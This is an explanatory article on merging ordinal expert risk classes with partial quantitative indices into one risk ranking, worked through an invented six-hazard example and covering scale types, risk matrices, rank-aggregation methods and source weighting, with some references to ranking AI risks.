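# Combining ordinal expert judgements with partial quantitative indices into one risk ranking

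## What is being combined into one ranking?

A risk ranking lists possible harms, or the things that could cause them, in order of how much risk each one poses. Food safety agencies rank contaminants in food, environmental agencies rank sources of pollution, and security departments rank threats at the border. The people who make these lists often have two kinds of evidence that can't be compared directly. Experts have sorted all the risks into ordered classes, such as low, moderate, high and critical. Some of those risks also have a number, perhaps from a laboratory test or a set of statistics, but the rest don't, because the measurement costs too much or nobody knows how to make it. To combine both kinds of evidence into one list, somebody has to decide how a class like "high" compares with a score of 60, which to believe when the two conflict, and where to place risks that have only a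 class.

### Risk, rating, index, ranking

The usual definition of risk combines the probability that a harm occurs with the severity of that harm. The European Union's AI Act defines it this way (European Commission, *Article 3*), and *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for governments, uses almost the same words (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes risk from hazard, which it defines as any event or activity that could cause harm. For example, an icy doorstep is a hazard, and how much risk it poses depends on how many people use the door, how likely they are to slip and how bad the fall would be.

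Neither definition specifies how to combine probability and severity, though multiplication is the common choice. Suppose a household has a 5% chance each year of having a £600 bicycle stolen, and a 0.5% chance of a burst pipe causing £20,000 of damage. The expected yearly losses are 0.05 × £600 = £30 for the bicycle and 0.005 × £20,000 = £100 for the pipe, so the pipe is the greater risk even though a burst is a tenth as likely as a theft. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, recommends this kind of likelihood-weighted ordering, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. A household with no savings might care more about the worst loss than the average one, and would then need a different formula.

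An ordinal rating is a judgement that places something in one of several ordered classes without giving the distances between them. The European avalanche danger scale, for example, has five levels. *Avalanche Danger Scale*, from the warning services behind the scale, explains that the danger in nature changes continuously and rises disproportionately, so the upper steps are bigger than the lower ones. Each level also covers a range of conditions, especially level 3, "considerable", so two slopes at the same level can differ considerably in danger.

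An index is a number, often built from several measurements, that stands in for the risk or part of it. For example, a lender cannot directly observe how likely a customer is to default, so it uses a credit score built from information such as past payments and current debts. An index or rating has partial coverage when it exists for some items but not others. A person who has just moved to the country may have no credit score, and the lender can infer very little from the missing score about whether that person would repay.

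A ranking puts items in order, with ties where the evidence cannot separate them. It holds less information than any numbers used to produce it. For example, the finishing order of a marathon shows who came second, but not whether they were four seconds or four minutes behind the winner.

*Multi-criteria analysis*, a 2009 British government manual on choosing between options, uses a table of seven toasters from the consumer magazine *Which?* that combines numbers with ratings. The table gives price in pounds, evenness of toasting in stars on a five-point scale, and ticks for features such as a warming rack. One toaster costs £18 and has the second-best star rating; another costs £25 and has the best. Whether the better rating is worth the extra £7 depends on how much better the toast is, which the stars don't show. According to the manual, people can judge such a table quickly and well by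 intuition, but they may also make unjustified assumptions and rank the options wrongly.

The same can happen with risks, where the assumptions are harder to spot and mistakes are more serious. A source here is any panel, index, test or report that supplies ratings or numbers. It is worth checking whether two sources are about the same thing before merging them.

### One kind of item and one target quantity

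A ranking orders a set of items by some amount, called its target quantity. For artificial intelligence, there are at least three plausible kinds of item. A ranking of risks, such as cyberattacks, fraud and loss of privacy, helps a government decide which harms deserve attention. A ranking of AI systems helps a testing body decide which one to examine first. A ranking of companies helps an investor or a regulator see whose safety practices are weakest. These rankings need not agree, since a company with careless practices may own a weak system that can do little damage.

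Mixing the kinds in one list counts the same harm more than once, and nobody could say what moving an item up one place would mean. For example, a ranking might put cyberattacks first, a particular chatbot second and the chatbot's developer third. Part of the risk from the developer is the risk from its chatbot, and part of the risk from the chatbot is that criminals use it for cyberattacks, so the list would count the harm from those attacks three times.

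Once the items are agreed, the quantity used to rank them still has to be defined. The definition needs to specify who is harmed, over what period, and with which precautions in place, and whether items are ordered by average harm or by the chance of a catastrophe. Small changes in the question can move an item a long way. In the survey of 24 AI risks by Saeri and colleagues, overreliance on AI came eighth when experts named their top concerns and twentieth when they rated severity. If one source ranks risks by concern and another by severity, they can disagree without either being wrong, and averaging them gives a number that measures neither concern nor severity.

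In AI, the easiest mistake of this sort is to read a capability score as a risk score. A capability score records how well a system does on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capabilities as indicators of risk, not measures of it. Its pilot study shows how much work it takes to get from one to the other. The study starts from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises whose difficulty the researchers gauge by the time the fastest human team needed. It ends at a scenario in which a criminal group tricks its way into a large company's network, installs malware and steals data or money.

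The scenario has six components:

- the number of groups that would try such an attack
- the number of attempts each would make in a year
- the probability that a group gets into the company's systems
- the probability that it then develops and deploys working malware
- the probability that it goes on to achieve its aims
- the economic damage from each successful attack

Expected yearly damage is the product of all six factors. The pilot study covered only the malware step. Cybersecurity experts started from a 25% chance that the step would succeed without help from a language model. They then estimated the chance of success for a group whose model could solve Cybench tasks up to a given difficulty. Their estimates were 30–35% for the models available at the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

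With the other five components fixed, expected damage rises by the same factor as the malware probability, which is 1.2 to 1.4 for the models of the day and 1.6 to 2.6 for the stronger model. Producing these factors required a scenario and a panel as well as the benchmark score. They cover only one step of one kind of attack and assume that the criminals can access the model's abilities. They are also uncertain, since only seven experts answered every question and Murray and colleagues report large divergence between them. The pilot is better evidence for how the translation works than for the size of the cyber risk.

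Capability scores can still serve as an index in a risk ranking, as long as whoever uses them states what the scores stand in for and how loosely they track it.

### What the ranking is for

Food Safety News' *FAO guide helps national agencies rank food safety risks* (2020) reports the view of the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) that national authorities have too few people and too little money to deal efficiently with every threat. A ranking helps them decide where to send inspectors, which diseases to watch more closely and what to tell the public. The FAO's procedure starts by defining the scope and purpose of the exercise, which includes choosing the hazards and foods to rank. This seems the right order, because the purpose determines which items belong on the list and which quantity should order them. Someone who starts from the available data will end up ranking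 whatever those data measure.

A ranking can also show that money is not going to the biggest risks. In 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared 31 sources of pollution, and published the results the next year as *Unfinished Business*. According to Resources' *Comparative Risk and the States*, the problems with the biggest risks, including indoor air pollution and radon, global warming and ozone depletion, were generally not budget priorities, and some were outside the agency's legal mandate. The US National Academies add that the agency's spending matched the public's view of which risks were important more closely than its own experts' view.

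The EPA's Science Advisory Board, which reviewed the work, distinguished ranking risks from ranking the actions that might reduce them. This distinction limits how useful any risk ranking can be for setting a budget. A very large risk that nobody knows how to reduce belongs at the top of a risk ranking but may deserve little money beyond research funding, while a moderate risk with a cheap remedy should perhaps be addressed at once.

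Many decisions do not need a full ranking. *Multi-criteria analysis* separates four tasks: picking the single best option, ranking all of them, drawing up a shortlist for closer study, and sorting the acceptable from the unacceptable. If a budget covers two investigations, decision-makers need to identify only the top two items, and settling fourth place against fifth is wasted effort. Tiers work just as well as a full ranking when the response is also graded, such as an emergency plan for every critical risk and a yearly review for every high one. A complete ranking is worth the effort mainly when nobody knows in advance how many items the budget will cover, so the people spending it must work down the list until the money runs out.

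A shortlist, however, requires more than an order. The US Department of Homeland Security once had to compare terrorism, smuggling, disease, pests and other cross-border threats, and identify the ones that stood out. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Susel, Lasley and colleagues, 2016) explains why the department could not do this with an existing method, in which a group deliberates until it has an order. An order alone does not show whether the top risk is materially bigger than the bottom one, let alone where a shortlist should end. The department therefore added a step that turned the order into a ratio scale, on which twice the number means twice the risk, and used that scale to choose the stand-out risks.

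### Six hazards, two sources

The example used to illustrate the methods is invented and small enough to work through by hand. A panel of experts has rated each of six hazards, A to F, as low, moderate, high or critical. Four of the six also have a score on a separate index from 0 to 100, where higher means riskier. The ratings and the index are both meant to measure the level of risk each hazard poses.

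| Hazard | Expert class | Index (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| A | critical | 55 |
| B | high | 80 |
| C | high | 40 |
| D | moderate | 60 |
| E | high | none |
| F | critical | none |

On the expert classes alone, A and F rank highest, B, C and E come next, and D is last. Six hazards make fifteen pairs, of which the panel puts eleven in order and leaves four tied. The classes don't show how far apart the hazards are. Critical might be just above high or ten times above it, and the step from moderate to high need not be the same size as the step from high to critical. This does no harm while the classes are used on their own, but it becomes a problem when someone wants to average "high" with an 80.

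The index gives a different order: B, D, A, C. The panel puts A a full class above B, but the index puts B 25 points above A. Six pairs have index values for both members, and the two sources agree on only two of them (A above C, B above D). They conflict on three pairs, A and B, A and D, and C and D. In the remaining pair, B and C, the panel has a tie and the index has B far ahead. The table doesn't show whether the panel is wrong, the index is wrong, or each captures a part of the risk that the other misses.

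E and F have no index value. F is one of only two critical hazards, so leaving it out of the ranking would lose a candidate for first place. But any number filled in would be a guess, and the expert classes offer little help because E is in the same class as B and C, whose index values are 80 and 40.

Evidence on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, has the same structure. Experts have assigned classes to many risks, but test scores exist for only a few. In their review, Bengio and colleagues describe how developers can choose which of their internal results to publish, and how much remains undisclosed. The sources also overlap, since at least six people co-wrote both that review and the survey by Saeri and colleagues.

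## Can ordinal ratings be added to numbers?

The easiest way to merge the panel's classes with the index is to replace each class with a number and take an average. The experts did not supply these numbers, so whoever chooses them also decides how far apart the classes are, and that decision can change which hazard ranks first.

### Scale types and the recoding test

The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales into four types according to what their numbers show.

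| Scale | What the numbers show | Changes that leave the scale intact | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| nominal | same or different | any swap of labels | numbers on football shirts |
| ordinal | order | any recoding that keeps the order | hardness of minerals |
| interval | order and size of differences | multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | temperature in Celsius |
| ratio | order, differences and ratios | multiplying by a positive constant | weight |

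According to Stevens, a statistic suits a scale if the changes in the third column don't affect it. When ranking risks, a conclusion drawn from ordinal ratings is therefore meaningful only if it holds under any recoding that keeps the classes in order. Otherwise, it depends partly on an arbitrary choice of numbers for the classes.

Suppose three experts rate one hazard low, low and critical, and all three rate another hazard moderate. If low is coded as 1, moderate as 2 and critical as 4, both hazards average 2. If critical is coded as 10 instead, the first hazard averages 4 and ranks higher. If critical stays at 4 and moderate is coded as 2.5, the second hazard ranks higher. The median rating is low for the first hazard and moderate for the second under every coding, so ranking by the median avoids this problem.

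Marichal and Mesiar explain in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (2009) that any order statistic passes the same test, so the panel could also use the highest rating each hazard received. That would put the first hazard on top, because one expert called it critical. Passing the test doesn't make a rule right, so someone still has to choose whether to follow the typical expert or the most worried one.

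### How recoding reverses A and B

For the six hazards, the average has to combine an ordinal class with a numerical index. Dividing the index by 100 puts it between 0 and 1, and low and critical can be coded as 0 and 1. The codes for moderate and high still have to be chosen. The table weights the class and the index equally, and compares evenly spaced codes with codes that have larger steps at the lower end.

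| Hazard | Index ÷ 100 | Average with codes 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | Average with codes 0, 0.6, 0.9, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (critical) | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| B (high) | 0.80 | 0.733 | 0.850 |
| C (high) | 0.40 | 0.533 | 0.650 |
| D (moderate) | 0.60 | 0.467 | 0.600 |

Switching from even steps to the uneven ones moves first place from A to B, although both codings are consistent with everything the panel said. A's score is constant because critical is fixed at 1, while B's score rises with the code for high and overtakes A's once that code exceeds 0.75. The panel gave no information about whether the code should be above or below 0.75.

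A more sophisticated formula would not help much. Marichal and Mesiar set out the case where each input has its own ordinal scale and can be recoded separately. Any continuous formula whose comparisons stay the same under all such recodings must depend on only one input. If the index too is trusted only for its order, such a formula can't use both the panel and the index. A rule that sorts by class first and uses the index to break ties also gives the same ranking after recoding, but the panel's class decides the order whenever the two sources conflict.

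Many statisticians think the test is too strict. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) retells Frederic Lord's story about a professor who sells football shirt numbers and is accused of selling unusually low ones to first-year students. Shirt numbers are only labels, so under Stevens's scheme nobody should average them, but the accusation is about their average. Velleman and Wilkinson argue that analysts should choose a method based on the question and the consequences of errors, and that statistics the scheme forbids have often proved useful for making decisions. Stevens himself granted averages on ordinal scales a "pragmatic sanction" because they often lead to fruitful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

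Analysts can rank hazards without settling this dispute in general, by checking which conclusions depend on the coding. Among the four hazards with an index value, A ranks above C, and B ranks above both C and D, under every coding. D ranks above A only if moderate is coded above 0.95, almost as bad as critical. C ranks above D as long as high is coded more than 0.2 above moderate. The average is therefore reliable for the first three comparisons and nearly so for A against D, but not for A against B or C against D.

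### The case against risk matrices

The best-known dispute over doing arithmetic with ordinal classes concerns the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood classes along one side and severity classes along the other. An assessor finds the cell where a hazard belongs and reads off a rating such as low, medium or high. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) lists 24 problems with the method and recommends replacing it with quantitative estimates. He argues that the numbers given to the classes are placeholders for words. Few people would multiply "high risk" by "moderate impact", but the same operation seems plausible once the words are replaced with 3 and 2.

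Krisper borrows an example from the risk analyst Tony Cox, who began the modern criticism of risk matrices. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under the American military standard MIL-STD-882C, both arguably count as frequent. A one-ounce spill is negligible, so the first leak is rated medium, while a ten-pound spill is marginal or critical, so the second is rated high. But five ounces an hour adds up to 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, so the leak with the lower rating loses more than five times as much fuel. The mistake occurs because the frequency class is so wide that it treats 840 spills a week the same as one.

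Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that this happens when severe events tend to be unlikely and likely events tend to be mild, a pattern it describes as quite common. For example, suppose a matrix splits both probability and severity at 0.5, and rates a hazard low if both are below 0.5 and medium if only one is above it.

| Probability | Severity (0–1) | Expected loss | Matrix rating |
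|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | medium |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | low |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | medium |

The hazard in the middle row has more than twice the expected loss of the others but gets the lowest rating. The matrix therefore ranks it wrongly against both of them, which is worse than chance, since a coin toss would order each pair correctly half the time.

Only part of this criticism applies to the six hazards. Their panel gave each hazard one overall class, so there were no separate likelihood and severity ratings to combine badly. Wide classes are still a problem, since B, C and E are all rated high but could differ as much as the two fuel leaks do. Coding the classes as numbers and averaging them with an index also means doing arithmetic on labels, which is the step Krisper objects to most.

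### When a rough score is good enough

Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) grants that simple linear scoring models can outperform intuition, provided their predictions have been checked against reality. It adds that organisations often use risk scoring methods without this check. Evidence for scoring models in general is therefore only weak support for an untested one.

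The defence is stronger when the score is used only for screening, to decide which items get a closer look. If the budget covers investigating two of the four indexed hazards, A and B are selected under both codings in the table, and under every other coding unless "moderate" is set above 0.95. If the budget covers only one, the choice depends entirely on the value assigned to "high".

Screening can still discard the wrong item. An inspector who looked only at highly rated leaks would ignore the one losing 52.5 pounds a week. It seems reasonable to use rough scores for a shortlist if any items near the cut-off that would cross it under a different coding also get a second look.

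### Attaching quantities to the classes

A panel can supply the missing distances between classes by defining each class as a numerical range. For instance, it can agree that low means expected damage of up to £1 million a year, moderate £1–10 million, high £10–100 million and critical anything above that. This also makes experts more likely to use the words in the same way. BCS's *risk assessment frames of reference* warns that terms like "high" and "low" can mean radically different things to different people. Saeri and colleagues attached anchors to the severity levels in their survey of AI risks.

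With these boundaries, each class is roughly ten times as bad as the one below it, so evenly spaced class numbers reflect the logarithm of the damage far better than the damage itself. Assessors using ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, rate severity, exposure and controllability on logarithmic scales and add the class numbers, which amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. This is one of the few cases where arithmetic on class numbers is justified, provided that each step on a scale really does multiply the quantity by the same factor.

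This works only if the boundaries are sharp. Krisper points out that the standard describes one exposure class as situations that occur "a few times a year" for the great majority of drivers, and the next as once a month or more for an average driver. A situation that occurs six times a year could go in either. In a borderline case, moving down one class can lower the required safety level from D, the strictest, to C, which he says halves the development effort, so companies have a strong reason to argue about the wording.

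Written anchors don't guarantee that people will use a scale the same way, either. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno (2021), in *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations*, studied a 2007 competition for student papers in operations management. The judges scored papers from 0 to 10, using a definition for each score. For example, 8 or 9 meant comparable to an average paper in three leading journals, and 3 or 4 meant that the paper would need a major revision. One paper's contribution to the field received 9 from one judge and 4.5 from another, although both ranked it first among the papers they read. Perhaps one judge was stricter, or perhaps they had different views of the paper and it happened to be the best that each had read.

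Even if the classes have perfect anchors, the index values must also be converted into the same units. Analysts cannot average £30 million a year with an index value of 80 until they decide what damage 80 represents. The cyber pilot by Murray and colleagues needed a scenario and an expert panel to translate benchmark scores into the success rate of just one step in an attack.

A panel can also give a probability for each class. Suppose the experts think B has a 10% chance of being moderate, 60% of being high and 30% of being critical, while for C the chances are 30%, 65% and 5%. A single-label rating would call both of them high. With £3 million, £30 million and £300 million as typical values for the three classes, the expected damage is

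- for B, 0.10 × 3 + 0.60 × 30 + 0.30 × 300 = £108.3 million
- for C, 0.30 × 3 + 0.65 × 30 + 0.05 × 300 = £35.4 million

So B is about three times as risky as C, a difference that the labels did not show. But most of B's total comes from the critical class, which has no upper limit, and £300 million is a guess at its typical value. If that value were £1 billion, B's total would be £318.3 million.

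The order of B and C does not depend on that guess. B is at least as likely as C to reach or exceed each class: 100% for both at moderate, 90% against 70% at high, and 30% against 5% at critical. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance, and it puts B ahead under any recoding. Figini and Giudici, in *Measuring risk with ordinal variables*, propose a risk measure between 0 and 1 whose ordering is consistent with stochastic dominance, and a way to calculate confidence intervals for it.

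Giving probabilities takes experts more work than giving labels. With four classes, an expert must give three probabilities per risk, since the fourth follows from the others, so 24 risks require 72 numbers instead of 24 labels. Alternatively, a statistical model can estimate the class boundaries from the data, if enough items have both a class and an index.

The US Department of Homeland Security used a quicker method to turn its ranking of border threats into a ratio scale. Susel and colleagues report that the department had no time for multiattribute methods such as the analytic hierarchy process, which builds weights and scores from many paired comparisons. A ranking contains no ratios, so the conversion required further judgements, and anyone who uses the resulting ratios is relying on those judgements as well as on the ranking.

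### Ranking without distances

Several methods use only the order in each source. The most cautious is dominance, which ranks one item above another if the first is at least as high in every source and higher in at least one. For the four indexed hazards, dominance ranks A above C, B above C and B above D. It leaves the other three pairs (A and B, A and D, C and D) unranked because the panel and the index order them oppositely.

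Five complete orders are compatible with those three results, so the rank intervals are first to third for A, first or second for B, third or fourth for C, and second to fourth for D. These results hold under any recoding of the classes, any order-preserving change to the index and any positive weights. But dominance ranks fewer and fewer pairs as sources are added. If five unrelated sources each ordered a pair at random, they would all agree only one time in sixteen.

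A Borda count always produces scores for a complete list. In each source's ranking, an item gets one point for every item below it and half a point for every item tied with it. On the panel's classes, A gets 3 points, B and C get 1.5 each, and D gets none. On the index, B gets 3, D gets 2, A gets 1 and C gets none. The totals are 4.5 for B, 4 for A, 2 for D and 1.5 for C.

This method assumes the missing distances by making every place in a list worth one point. As a result, the order of two hazards can depend on which other hazards are on the list. Without D, A gets 2 points from the panel and 1 from the index, while B gets 0.5 and 2. A now leads by 3 to 2.5, although the information about A and B hasn't changed.

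Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno summarise Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the order of two items should not depend on a third. They also cite Ralph Keeney's 1976 proof that averaging numerical scores does meet the conditions, assuming all the judges use the same scale.

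Partial lists also cause problems for Borda counts. If the panel ranks all six hazards and the index ranks only four, omitting F, then F gets 4.5 points from the panel and none from the index. It comes third, behind A with 5.5 and B with 5. Dividing each total by the number of comparisons the hazard took part in puts F first on the same evidence, with 0.9 points per comparison against 0.69 for A.

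Kemeny's method finds the ranking that disagrees least with the sources. In 1962, John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proposed measuring disagreement pair by pair. A pair in opposite orders counts as one reversal, and a pair tied in only one ranking counts as half. For the four indexed hazards, any strict order compatible with dominance has a total of 3.5. The conflicting pairs A–B, A–D and C–D each add one reversal, because either order contradicts the panel or the index. Placing B above C adds the remaining half, since the panel has them tied. All five orders allowed by dominance therefore share the lowest total. With two equally weighted sources, Kemeny's method settles none of the conflicts, and allowing ties only adds more rankings with the same total.

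Computing the best ranking gets harder as the list grows. Six items have 720 strict orders, which a computer can check almost instantly, but 24 items have about 6 × 10²³. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno replace the count of reversals with a smoother penalty that a computer can minimise quickly, though the answer is approximate.

To handle partial lists, they count only the pairs that a source covers and divide by the number of those pairs, so that a long list doesn't dominate a short one. For the six hazards, the panel covers fifteen pairs and the index six, so contradicting the panel on a pair adds a penalty of 1/15, while contradicting the index adds 1/6. Each index comparison therefore counts two and a half times as much as a panel comparison, and a step intended to treat the two sources equally settles all three conflicts in the index's favour. The consensus ranking is F, B, D, A, C, with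 E tied with either B or C.

### Trying every coding

Another way to handle the unknown distances is to try many possible values. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, which Lahdelma, Miettinen and Salminen extended to ordinal criteria in 2003, samples numerical codes that preserve the order of the ratings and records the share of samples in which each item takes each rank. For the six hazards, a computer would draw two random numbers between 0 and 1, use the smaller as the code for moderate and the larger as the code for high, calculate the averages and rank the hazards. It would repeat this thousands of times. With equal weights and only the four indexed hazards, the example is small enough to calculate the shares exactly.

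| Hazard | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56.25% | 43.5% | 0.25% | 0% |
| B | 43.75% | 56.25% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 64% | 36% |
| D | 0% | 0.25% | 35.75% | 64% |

Dominance alone allowed D to be second, but the table shows that this happens in only one coding in 400. It also shows how fragile A's lead is. The method can sample the weights at the same time. If every split between panel and index is equally likely, A comes first in 49% of cases.

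The 56.25% is the share of codings that put A first when all codings count equally, not the probability that A is the greatest risk. Experts often know something about the spacing between ratings as well as their order. Suppose the panel agrees that each step up is at least as large as the one before, as on the avalanche scale. High then can't have a code above 2/3, since the last step must be at least as big as each of the two below it. B overtakes A only with a code above 0.75, so A now always comes first. Sampling more codings without this constraint could not have settled that comparison. The share of codings that rank C above D also rises, from 64% to 76%.

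### Combining ratings and rankings directly

The student paper competition is a useful test of methods that combine ratings and rankings, because the judges supplied both. Each of the 63 judges scored and ranked only three to five of the 58 papers. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno sought the consensus scores that minimise the sum of two penalties. The ranking penalty is the share of reversed pairs described above. The rating penalty compares the gaps between scores. If a judge scored one paper two points above another, the penalty grows as the consensus gap departs from two points. Since only gaps count, the result does not change if a judge marks every paper two points low.

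Papers 14 and 54 each received a 5 for contribution from one of their judges. The judge who gave paper 14 a 5 had an average score of 7.0 and ranked it fourth of five, while the judge who gave paper 54 a 5 had an average of 3.6 and ranked it first of five. Using scores alone, the consensus put paper 14 ahead, 7.5 to 7. With the rankings included, paper 54 tied for second place and paper 14 tied for eighth.

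The combined result stayed close to both kinds of evidence. Its total distance from the judges' scores was 8.17, against 7.36 for a consensus fitted to the scores alone, and its distance from their rankings was 13.93 against 13.85. These figures measure agreement with the judges, but they can't show that the combined ranking is more accurate, because nobody knows the true order of the papers.

Escobedo, Moreno-Centeno and Yasmin (2022) returned to the same competition in *An axiomatic distance methodology for aggregating multimodal evaluations*. They replaced the single score for contribution with each judge's average over six attributes, and allowed finer consensus scores. Paper 57 came first and paper 54 second, much as before, but paper 10 fell from a tie for second to ninth. The choice of what to include in a score can matter as much as the method of combining it with the ranking.

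Escobedo and colleagues also ran simulations with a known true order, and report that combining both kinds of data recovers it effectively from noisy judgements. They generated each judge's ranking from the true order and then generated scores to match that ranking, with some error, so the scores and rankings measured the same thing. A risk panel and an index may measure different things, so the simulations are weaker evidence for merging them.

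Pearce and Erosheva (2023), in *Modeling Preferences*, describe their earlier Mallows-Binomial model as the first to analyse rankings and ratings jointly without converting one into the other. It assumes that each item has an underlying quality that affects both its rating and its ranking. Ratings follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a fixed number of tosses of a biased coin, and rankings are less probable the more they disagree with the order of the qualities. The model allows for judges who contradict themselves by giving one item a better rating but ranking another above it. It also provides a measure of uncertainty, unlike the algorithmic methods the paper reviews.

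They also list its drawbacks. It needs complete rankings or lists of each judge's top few, so it doesn't work when judges saw different items. It assumes all the judges share one underlying order. Its rankings violate a standard axiom of choice theory, under which the presence of a third item should not affect the choice between two others.

Pearce and Erosheva's newer model replaces the ranking part. Reversed so that larger numbers mean greater risk, the model gives the probability that a judge ranks one item above another as 1 / (1 + e^(−θd)). The term d is the first item's level minus the second's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and θ measures how strongly the judges agree. When d is 0.1, the probability is 73% for θ = 10 and 98% for θ = 40. The model accepts partial lists and can divide judges into groups with different views. Pearce and Erosheva apply it to peer review and to a survey in which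 Japanese adults ranked ten kinds of sushi and rated them on a five-point scale, with many ratings missing.

The binomial part treats the rating points as equally spaced, the assumption that reversed the order of A and B at the start. This may be harmless for a carefully designed score from 0 to 10, but it is much less plausible for the labels low, moderate, high and critical. Both models also rely on differences among many judges, but each of the six hazards has only one panel rating and at most one index value.

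Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno's two penalties do work with so little data. With the panel as the ranking and the index as the rating, they put A and F first, then B, C and E, then D, which is the panel's order. They do so because consensus scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D incur a rating penalty of only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, while keeping the index values unchanged would incur a ranking penalty of at least 0.37. Although this calculation and Kemeny's method are both set up to give the two sources equal weight, the consensus follows the panel here, where the index enters as a set of scores, but followed the index on every conflict when it entered Kemeny's method as a ranking.

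## How should the sources be weighted?

The averages so far have mostly given the panel and the index equal weight. The general formula is the weighted sum:

combined score = w × panel code + (1 − w) × index score

Here w is the panel's weight, a number between 0 and 1. With more sources, each gets its own weight and the weights add up to 1. The formula needs a value from every source, so for now it covers only hazards A to D.

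### What a weight means

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) explains that the ratio of two weights in a weighted sum is a rate of exchange. It is how far one variable must rise to make up for a one-unit fall in the other, although people tend to read weights as measures of importance. If the expert classes are evenly spaced (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1) and have weight w, and the index is divided by 100 and has weight 1 − w, one class is worth 33.3 × w/(1 − w) index points. At equal weights, that is about 33 points.

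A's one-class lead over B outweighs B's 25-point lead on the index only if w exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. C is one class above D but 20 points below it on the index, so C outranks D only if w exceeds 3/8, or 0.375. Nobody has to settle on an exact weight to rank these hazards. They only have to decide whether one class is worth more than 25 index points, less than 20, or something in between. (Below a weight of about 0.07, D also overtakes A, but few people would trust the panel that little.)

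The right weights depend on what the sources measure. If one source measures how many people are harmed and another measures how badly, the weights are a value judgement that no data can show to be wrong. If both measure the same quantity with some error, as in the six-hazard example, the weights should reflect each source's accuracy. Most weighting methods come from multi-criteria decision analysis, where weights express values, so they suit the six-hazard example only loosely.

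### Rescaling changes the exchange rate

Sources in different units need a common scale before they can be added. Min-max rescaling subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, so scores run from 0 to 1. Z-scoring subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Rank rescaling replaces each value with its place in the order, as in the Borda count.

The table shows each method applied to both sources. "Full scale" uses the ends of each scale, low to critical and 0 to 100, while "observed range" uses the lowest and highest values among the four hazards.

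| Rescaling | Panel weight above which A beats B | Panel weight above which C beats D | Order at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| min-max, full scale | 0.43 | 0.38 | A, B, C, D |
| min-max, observed range | 0.56 | 0.50 | B, A, then C and D tied |
| z-scores | 0.55 | 0.497 | B, A, C, D |
| ranks | 0.57 | 0.57 | B, A, D, C |

Equal weights produce four different results from the same data. The four index values span only 40 of the 100 possible points, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 makes each point count 2.5 times as much. The class codes already span two thirds of their range, so rescaling makes each step count only 1.5 times as much. The index therefore gains influence, and B ranks first.

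Paruolo and colleagues find advantages in both min-max scores and z-scores. Analysts can compare results from year to year on a fixed scale, but not with z-scores if the mean and spread have changed. Z-scores may also work poorly when a few values are extreme. Min-max scores based on the observed range have a similar weakness, since a new hazard with an index of 5 would change the exchange rate for all the others. Using the ends of the full scale as the minimum and maximum seems safest where those ends are meaningful. Whichever method they use, analysts should rescale before choosing weights, because the same weight means something different on another scale.

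### Asking people for weights

Equal weights need no procedure, which makes them easy to defend against a charge of bias. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that simple scoring models can beat intuition even when all the weights are equal. Danielson (2023) writes in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* that many analysts once thought better weights were not worth the effort of collecting them. But the effect of equal weights depends on how the evidence is divided into sources. If the panel published its ratings in two reports, and an analyst counted each report as a source, the panel's share of the total weight would rise from a half to two thirds.

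In swing weighting, a decision-maker directly judges the exchange rate between the sources' scales. They imagine a hazard at the bottom of every scale and pick the source whose rise from bottom to top would add most to the risk. That rise, or swing, gets 100 points. The decision-maker then scores the other swings relative to it and divides each score by the total to get the weights.

Suppose a decision-maker thinks that going from low to critical matters as much as going from 0 to 100 on the index. Both swings get 100 points, so both weights are 0.5, and A ranks first on the full scale. If the analyst switches to the observed range, the swings shrink to two of the three class steps and 40 of the 100 index points. They should then get 67 and 40 points, which gives the panel a weight of 0.625 and keeps A first. The method fails when people ignore the ranges and answer from a general sense of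 which source matters more. Someone who still gave each swing 100 points would rank B first, even though their preferences hadn't changed.

Pairwise comparison, the basis of the analytic hierarchy process, derives weights from judgements of how many times more important one source is than another, usually on a scale from 1/9 to 9. Suppose someone adds a record of past incidents as a third source. They judge the panel twice as important as the index, the index three times as important as the record, and the panel four times as important as the record. These judgements are inconsistent, because the first two imply that the panel is six times as important as the record. A common remedy is to choose the weights whose ratios are closest to the judgements on a logarithmic scale. Here the weights are 0.56 for the panel, 0.32 for the index and 0.12 for the record, which makes the panel about 4.6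 times as important as the record.

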